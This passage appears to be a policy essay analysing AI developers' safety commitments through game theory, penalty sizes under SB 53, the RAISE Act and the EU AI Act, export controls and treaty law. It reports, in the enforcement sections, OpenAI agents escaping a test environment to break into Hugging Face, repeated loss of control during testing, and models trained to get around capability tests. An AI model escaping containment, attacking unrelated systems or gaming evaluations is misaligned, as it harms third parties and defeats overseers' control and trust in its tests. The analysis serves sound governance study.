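If the competitor complies with probability *p*, complying is worth 4*p* on average and relaxing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Complying is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from complying and 2.6 from relaxing, so it relaxes. If both developers think this way, each gets 2, although each would get 4 if both complied.

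Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer if they all cooperate, but each may run off after a hare instead. The only obstacle is doubt about whether the other developer will comply. A developer that is sure its competitor will comply wants to comply too, because complying gives it 4 instead of 3.

Now suppose that relaxing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the developer could capture most of the market. Relaxing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Complying would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer that is certain its competitor will comply does better by relaxing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' situation as one.

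A binding matching rule can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one developer commits to complying if its competitor complies and relaxing if its competitor relaxes. The competitor can no longer get 5 by relaxing alone. It can comply and get 4 or relax and get 2, so it complies.

The rule must bind the developer that adopts it. Once the competitor has complied, that developer could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by breaking its promise, and a competitor that foresees this will not comply. An honest announcement and good information may be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires something that deters the developer from breaking its promise, such as an enforceable contract. Anthropic's conditional commitments are better suited to a stag hunt because the company can rewrite them.

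Two matching promises can also leave both sides waiting. If each developer promises to comply only if the other does, both keep their promises whether both comply or neither does. They need a common starting date, or a third party that announces when the condition is met.

The situation probably varies by safeguard. In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Altman replied on X with the same promise for OpenAI. That looks like a stag hunt, or like a measure easy enough to adopt alone. A long halt in training looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that kept going while the others stopped might gain a decisive lead. Axios notes that roughly 40% of the stock market is linked to expectations about AI, which suggests how much is at stake.

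The payoff for complying alone also matters. If a safeguard were cheap enough to make complying alone worth 3 instead of the 0 in the original table, complying would be worth 3 + *p*. That is always more than the 2 + *p* from not complying, so the developer should comply whatever its competitor does. Attaching conditions to such a safeguard would give up protection for no good reason.

These payoffs don't include harm to the public, so an outcome worth 2 to each developer could be a disaster for everyone else. A matching rule can be fair between two developers and still leave both imposing risks they have a duty to avoid.

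### How many have to join

With more than two developers, a conditional promise must specify how many have to comply before it takes effect. Treaties often do this with a minimum-participation clause. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, to join before it could take effect.

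Suppose five developers can each choose to comply with a standard. A developer that complies gives up 3 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to each of the five, including itself.

| Developers that comply | Result for each that complies | Result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose each of five developers loses 3 by complying with a safety standard, and each one that complies gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without an agreement, nobody complies, because a developer would lose 3 and get back only 1. If an agreement takes effect only when all five join, each has a reason to join, because it gets 2 if they all do and 0 if it stays out. But a single developer that refuses for any other reason can block the agreement.

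If the agreement needs only four members, it can survive one refusal. When exactly four have joined, each prefers to stay, because leaving would reduce its result from 1 to 0. But the fifth developer gets 4 without doing anything, so each would like to be the one that stays out. This recreates the game of Chicken that Chahboun describes. Raising the minimum gives each party a stronger reason to join but also more power to obstruct.

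The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a very high minimum for participation can fail. It can take effect only if 44 named countries ratify it, and nearly three decades after it opened for signature in 1996, some still had not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power.

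Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a sufficiently capable model has strong safety measures. Suppose there are four such competitors. Each has an 80% chance of having strong safety measures, and if it does, Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence of them. If all these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that any given competitor meets the condition, but only a 17% chance that all four do.

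A promise with such a demanding condition can require almost nothing of the company that makes it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism of Anthropic's June slowdown pledge, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, set a somewhat vaguer condition, according to EM360Tech. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced frontier developers in several countries to take part, along with rules on when it starts, when it ends and who checks compliance. "Several" allows an agreement without every competitor, though Anthropic does not specify how many would be enough.

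A better condition would probably depend on developers' capability as well as their number, just as the Montreal Protocol took effect based on both the number of countries that joined and their consumption of ozone-depleting substances. For example, an agreement could take effect once it covered the three most capable developers and 90% of the computing power used for frontier training. Under that rule, a small company far behind the frontier could not release everyone else from their promises, but one of the leaders could.

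### How to check that others comply

A developer with a conditional commitment needs to know whether others have met the condition. In the stag hunt above, the developer should comply only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its competitor complies. Suppose its confidence starts at 50%, and an inspector clears 90% of developers that comply and 20% of those that don't. A favourable inspection raises its confidence to 82%, so it complies. If the inspector instead cleared 60% of developers that don't comply, a favourable inspection would raise its confidence only to 60%, which is below the threshold, so it would still relax.

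Some promises are much harder to check than others. Outsiders can try to get around the filters on a public model, but they can't see whether a company has postponed training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next model or will see when training begins. The author still believes the company changed its schedule, because its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

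Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, because they can examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic promised unconditionally to admit such evaluators. This is sensible, because a company that waits for proof of its competitors' compliance before admitting evaluators makes it harder for anyone to know who is complying. According to Mowshowitz, however, developers have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

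Checking compliance across borders is harder still. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. This work can begin before either country agrees to any limit.

### Proposals for joint limits in 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. In the text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down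 yet.

In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan combines unconditional and conditional steps. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, because some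 steps may be much harder than others.

Companies responded more favourably than governments. Altman and Elon Musk expressed support, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A competitor's public support is encouraging but proves little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants the other to slow down and can gain by supporting a limit it does not expect to take effect.

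Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, shows how a promise made alone differs from one that would bind everyone. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He would therefore accept a delay four to six times as long if his competitors had to accept it too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, which goes beyond any delay its policy clearly required.

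Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal a few hours later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans AI could become. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on a series of limits, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

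Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that all parties accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. A joint limit could forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity until they show that their safeguards are strong enough.

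Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This could make a model much better at hacking or research, and so more dangerous, but the model would stay within the limit because it would be no better at predicting text.

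Limiting computing power instead would have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training. A developer could keep to a limit on computing power and still advance quickly. Kaplan's objections do not rule out a joint limit, but they suggest it would need several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities. It would also need evaluators inside each company who could tell when the developer was training its models to get around those tests.

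## The case for enforcing the standard on those who do not comply

Evaluators who catch a developer evading a limit can only report it, so someone else has to stop or penalise the developer. People who favour enforcement think a competitor's non-compliance is a reason to act against that competitor, not to relax the standard. Similarly, cities usually respond to speeding with cameras and fines rather than by raising the speed limit.

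Enforcement addresses the source of the problem, which is the advantage the fifth developer gains by refusing the safeguard. If a regulator removes that advantage, the four careful developers no longer have to choose between falling behind and lowering their own protection. Enforcement also makes the fifth developer responsible for the shortfall it caused. Hobbes exempted whoever has to perform first because that party had no assurance that the others would follow, and enforcement ends the exemption by providing that assurance.

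The prisoner's dilemma between two developers shows roughly how much enforcement is necessary. Each developer gets 4 if both comply, 5 if it relaxes alone, 2 if both relax and 0 if it complies alone. Suppose a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 on any developer that relaxes. Relaxing alone is then worth 3.5, less than the 4 from complying together. But a developer that expects its competitor to relax still does better by relaxing too, since it gets 0.5 instead of 0. The penalty has only turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer still has to trust the other to comply. Once the expected penalty is above 2, complying is better whatever the competitor does.

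### How large a penalty has to be

Regulators do not catch every breach, so the penalty has to be larger than the gain from the breach. The economist Gary Becker made the calculation standard in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the breach. If a developer would gain $20 million by skipping a safeguard, the penalty must be above $40 million when the chance of having to pay is 50%, and above $200 million when the chance is 10%.

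To make the breach unprofitable on average, a court would have to take back the developer's $20 million profit and add a fine of more than $20 million. Taking back the profit alone is not enough, because half the time the developer keeps the $20 million and half the time it ends up where it started.

Real companies also lose customers, staff and goodwill when a breach becomes public, so a smaller fine may sometimes be enough. But no fine can match the harm from a catastrophe. A developer that caused $1 trillion of damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and it knows this beforehand. Penalties therefore have to apply when a developer lacks a required safeguard, before anything goes wrong.

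### What the laws require, and what they can charge

California's SB 53 applies before anything has gone wrong. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must follow their own published frameworks. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists further duties, including public reports on each model's capabilities and risks, regular summaries of internal risk assessments for the state's emergency services office, and channels for whistleblowers. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. As enacted, SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

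New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts similar duties on the same kind of company if it develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* compares this with California, where they generally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, as published by Public.Law, these penalties also apply to a developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

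The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

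| Law | Penalties available from | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it can deter at a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover |

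On these figures, neither state law would deter the $20 million breach. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would leave the developer $19 million better off. To bring the total fines above $40 million, a prosecutor would have to prove at least 41 separate violations in California, or 15 in New York, and win the maximum fine for each.

California and New York both considered larger penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even at the old levels, a single fine would have been less than $40 million.

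The European ceiling on fines is far higher for a large developer because it rises with turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, which at a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation that would gain it just under €300 million. The Commission may never impose that much. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects orders to correct problems to outnumber big fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until compliance is proven could hurt more than a fine, which seems right for a company whose lead lasts a few months.

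Illinois has tried to raise the chance of detection. In July 2026 it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If audits raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter the $20 million breach would fall from $40 million to about $22 million, but a $1 million fine would still be far too small.

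### The White House Accord and the FTC

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no fines and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to set up internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and keep those models out of systems they are not supposed to enter. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

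The accord also gives companies a lot of freedom. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no common auditor and that the document sets no single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this freedom an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce the controls, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. They committed less firmly on the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet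 by that date.

If a company misses one of these dates, the most likely enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Cato Institute notes that it could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the FTC has retreated from cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. In December 2025, for example, it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A case against a developer that announced an auditor but never hired one would be much closer to those the FTC still brings.

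However, the FTC's usual remedy is weak. For a first deception, it generally obtains an order forbidding the company to do it again, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. A developer could in effect commit one breach without being fined, and if its model can cause a catastrophe, one breach may be enough to cause it.

Punishing broken promises can also backfire. If the FTC acted against a company that promised an audit and skipped it, while a competitor that never promised one faced no action, every company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. The Cato Institute raises the related problem of a new frontier company that has not signed the Accord. Courts might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care and apply it to companies that haven't signed, but that would take years.

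### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, the most drastic intervention of the year. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, rather than a safety law or a promise. The models came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also describes how OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the analysis concludes that the government had created one in practice.

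This is a powerful deterrent. If the two models had earned $10 million a day (an invented figure), 19 days without them would have cost Anthropic $190 million, or 190 times California's maximum penalty for a violation. The government also didn't have to win a lawsuit first.

But a sanction can enforce a standard only if companies know how to avoid being sanctioned. The Cato Institute asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls under the Accord are "robust", whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action, and whether the punishment would be a fine or a ban like the one Anthropic faced. Until the government answers, a developer can't tell whether paying for another safeguard would make a ban less likely, and it may decide to spend the money on good relations with officials instead.

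### What regulators have done so far

The largest case against a frontier developer concerns an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, for weeks missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI had also admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

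The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are much older than frontier AI. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed that law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, as reported by Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The fines in the case could be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but the state's other demands matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It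 also wants a court order that would amount to a safety standard for one developer. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments.

In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This complaint has some force, because a state that enforces a standard against only one company creates another form of the uneven burden that enforcement is supposed to remove. But enforcement has to start with some company, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

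Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November to make all five halt further development. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults.

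OpenAI has been accused of violating SB 53, but apparently no one has been penalized under the law. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, this is the kind of breach the law was written for, and the state could collect at most $1 million per violation.

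The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. About two weeks later, it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said it covers unfair and deceptive practices and began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The agency has not said whether it found any violation.

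The European Commission has so far only asked for information. It sent its first formal requests under the AI Act in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January.

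Those investigations may begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and the models in the July attack were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Act does not apply during tests but does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, a developer could test a dangerous model carelessly without breaking the Act, as long as the model happened not to escape.

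Much of what regulators know comes from the companies, which may have a financial reason to hide incidents. OpenAI publicly announced the July attack and supplied the figure of 80 incidents that now appears in the case against it. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than $25 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for failing to report, so nearly all of the deterrent has to come from elsewhere. A regulator that wants honest reports should punish concealment far more heavily than the incident itself.

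### Developers and models out of reach

Many of these penalties apply only to companies above a certain revenue. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that New York reserves civil enforcement for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and SB 53 uses the same threshold. New York had originally defined large developers by computing power. Under the revenue threshold, a new company with rich investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and face none of these fines. The threshold makes sense for protecting small businesses, but a model's ability to help build a weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue.

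A regulator's power over a foreign company also depends on what the company has to lose in the regulator's jurisdiction. The EU AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the August requests went to Chinese companies as well. But a company with no European customers, staff or bank accounts can ignore a fine.

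Enforcement is harder still for open-weight models. The Commission does not exempt the most advanced of them from the Act's safety duties, according to Arab48. Their developers can be fined like any others, and the prospect of a fine may deter them before release. After release, punishment achieves little, because the developer can't recall copies on thousands of private computers. Many of the people who then strip out the safeguards will be anonymous, and most could not pay a large fine. Almost all enforcement therefore has to come before release, when the regulator knows least about what people will do with the models.

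### When competitors try to enforce a standard

Developers might try to fill these gaps themselves, for instance by agreeing to refuse business to anyone who drops a safeguard, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The law is suspicious of agreements to hold back a product, much as it forbids agreements to raise prices, because both give customers less for their money.

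Publicly approving of a competitor's essay is fairly weak evidence of a secret pact. A written agreement with inspections and penalties for leaving would be much stronger evidence. The features that would make a joint promise enforceable also make it look like a cartel, so the suit could discourage serious agreements more than empty ones.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A law that sets the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to obey it have not made an agreement with each other.

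### Trade measures and clubs

A government that can't fine a foreign developer can still stop it from selling its products in the country. When several governments do this together, economists call the arrangement a club. Members share a benefit, and those who don't follow the rules go without it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, many countries joined even when the tariff was quite small, but getting them to join was much harder when the carbon price was high.

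The Montreal Protocol used a more targeted measure, banning trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell them, so joining became more attractive.

For frontier AI, the shared benefit could be access to customers. Suppose an outside developer saves $200 million a year by skipping a safeguard and earns $500 million a year in the club's markets. If the club excludes models without the safeguard, the developer is better off adopting it. If the developer earns only $50 million there, it is better off staying out. A club of two small countries would influence few developers, but one that included the United States and the EU could influence every company that wants to sell worldwide. Even the larger club would have much less influence on a developer that sells mainly in its home market or is funded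 by a government.

Restricting access to advanced chips might work better against such a developer, since it needs them wherever its customers are. But this gives the developer a reason to comply only if complying would restore its access. The United States has restricted chip exports to China in various forms since 2022, regardless of whether a Chinese developer uses good safeguards.

Trade measures also provoke retaliation. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Newsit reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. Beijing would similarly accuse a club that excluded Chinese models of targeting Chinese companies, and would complain that the leading companies had written the club's rules. Members would strengthen their position by enforcing the standard on their own companies first.

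### Whether relaxing can be a punishment

If fines are too small and trade measures too slow, a careful developer might consider punishing a non-compliant competitor by relaxing its own safeguards. Countries have a similar option under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which lets them suspend a treaty after a "material breach". A breach is material if a party wrongly repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has many parties, the other parties can suspend it by unanimous agreement. A country specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the offender alone. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

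That last rule suits disarmament. If one of five countries secretly rebuilds its arsenal, the other four are in danger for as long as they stay disarmed. A developer could argue that a competitor's breach changes its position just as radically, because the competitor may soon have an overwhelming lead.

Even so, Article 60 is stricter than the escape clauses in company frameworks. It applies only when a party breaks the treaty, so under the same rule a competitor that never accepted a standard would give the others no right to suspend it. Under Article 65, a country must normally also notify the other parties and wait at least three months, which gives the offender time to respond or correct the breach. OpenAI's clause does not require a broken promise or advance notice.

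The analogy fits less well when it comes to who gets hurt. When a country suspends tariff cuts for a partner that broke a trade agreement, the partner's exporters lose sales, but when a developer removes its filter against weapons requests, the public loses protection and the competitor loses at most some of its cost advantage. In the earlier example of five developers, the yearly risk of a catastrophe was 1.8% while four used the safeguard. If those four dropped it to punish the fifth, the risk would rise to 4.9%, and the fifth would bear a tiny part of that increase.

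A threat to relax safeguards might still deter a competitor that feared a catastrophe. But such a competitor would have had less reason to drop its own safeguards, so the threat is least likely to work on the developers that most need deterring.

Article 60 makes an exception for cases where suspension would hurt people who did not commit the breach. Its fifth paragraph rules out suspending "provisions relating to the protection of the human person" in humanitarian treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, and specifically mentions bans on reprisals. An army may not retaliate for the mistreatment of prisoners by mistreating its own, because the protection belongs to the prisoners, who have broken no rules. Members of the public are in much the same position when two AI companies are in dispute over a safeguard.

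The exception does not cover everything that keeps people safe. Countries may suspend arms control treaties, even though these protect millions of people. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, because it had concluded that Russia was violating the treaty. It could at least argue that building such missiles again would protect its own population and allies. The suspension did not restore compliance. Russia suspended the treaty too, and the treaty ended that August.

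So it matters whom a safeguard protects and whether suspending it would protect anyone. Removing a weapons filter as a punishment clearly fails this test, because it exposes the public to harm and protects nobody. Resuming development after a competitor breaks a joint pause is more like rearming, and could be justified if falling behind would endanger the public more than continuing. The reason would then be defence rather than punishment, and the developer would have to show that its work made people safer.

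A developer that only wants to punish a competitor can withdraw something the competitor values and the public doesn't depend on. It could stop selling the competitor access to its own models or end a joint commercial project. It would lose some revenue, but if it acted alone, it would be much less likely to be accused of running a cartel.

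## Whether one developer's compliance still lowers total risk

A developer has a much stronger case for keeping its safeguards if they still prevent harm after a competitor has dropped its own. Whether they do depends on the type of risk, because the dangers from several developers combine differently for accidents, misuse and loss of control.

### Independent accidents

In the earlier example of five developers, the safeguard cuts each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. If one developer refuses the safeguard, the total risk is 1.8%. If a second developer then drops the safeguard too, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.998³ × 0.99², or about 0.974, so the risk rises to 2.6%.

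The second developer's compliance therefore lowers the total risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points a year, almost exactly as much as it would if everyone else complied. The tiny difference comes from years in which another developer causes a catastrophe anyway.

Those years matter much more if the non-complier is extremely dangerous. If the fifth developer's yearly risk were 50%, another developer's safeguard would lower the total by only 0.4 percentage points. Cutting the fifth developer's risk from 50% to 49% would lower the total by about 1 point, so the careful developers should put more effort into changing what the fifth one does.

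Compliance raises total risk only if it increases the other developers' risk by more than the 0.8 points it saves. This could happen if users leave the careful developer for the careless one, since Williams and colleagues expect accident risk to grow with the number of people using risky models. Suppose risk is proportional to use, and a developer that keeps its safeguard loses a quarter of its users to the fifth developer. Its own risk falls to 0.15%, and the fifth developer's rises by 0.25 points. The remaining risk and the increase add up to 0.4 points, compared with 1 point if the developer had dropped the safeguard and kept its users. Even if it lost every user, total risk would be no higher than if it had dropped the safeguard.

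But compliance can raise total risk if the fifth developer is more dangerous than the careful developer would be without the safeguard. If each user were three times as risky at the fifth developer as at the careful developer without the safeguard, compliance would raise total risk once more than about 29% of the careful developer's users switched. A developer that uses this argument to justify relaxing its safeguards therefore needs evidence that its competitor is unusually dangerous and that many users would switch to it.

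### Misuse and the least guarded model

Attackers can choose which model to use, so one model without safeguards may make everyone else's filters ineffective. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor's.

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know about the competitor's risky model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about dangerous abilities may not be public and attackers may simply use the best-known model.
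- **Low switching costs.** Attackers must be able to change models easily. They probably can in most cases, but running an open-weight model may take computing power and skill that some attackers lack.
- **No complementarities.** Using both models must give attackers no more help than using one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold.

Suppose 100 would-be attackers try to use the careful developer's model and its filter stops them all. If 75% of them know about an unguarded competitor and 80% of those manage to switch, 60 get help and 40 do not. The filter then keeps fewer than half of the attackers from getting help, but removing it would still increase the number who do by two-thirds, from 60 to 100.

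Each additional unguarded model gives attackers who still lack help another chance to get it. The table compares the filter with the accident safeguard from the five-developer case, on the assumption that 60% of the attackers still without help find and switch to each additional model.

| Competitors without the safeguard | Accident risk that one developer's safeguard removes | Attackers that one developer's filter stops |
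|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 points | 100 |
| 1 | 0.79 points | 40 |
| 2 | 0.78 points | 16 |
| 3 | 0.77 points | 6 |
| 4 | 0.77 points | 3 |

A safeguard against accidents keeps nearly all its value however many competitors refuse to adopt one, while a filter against misuse soon loses most of its value as more of them refuse. A developer could therefore have good reason to drop its misuse filter but no reason to drop its accident safeguard.

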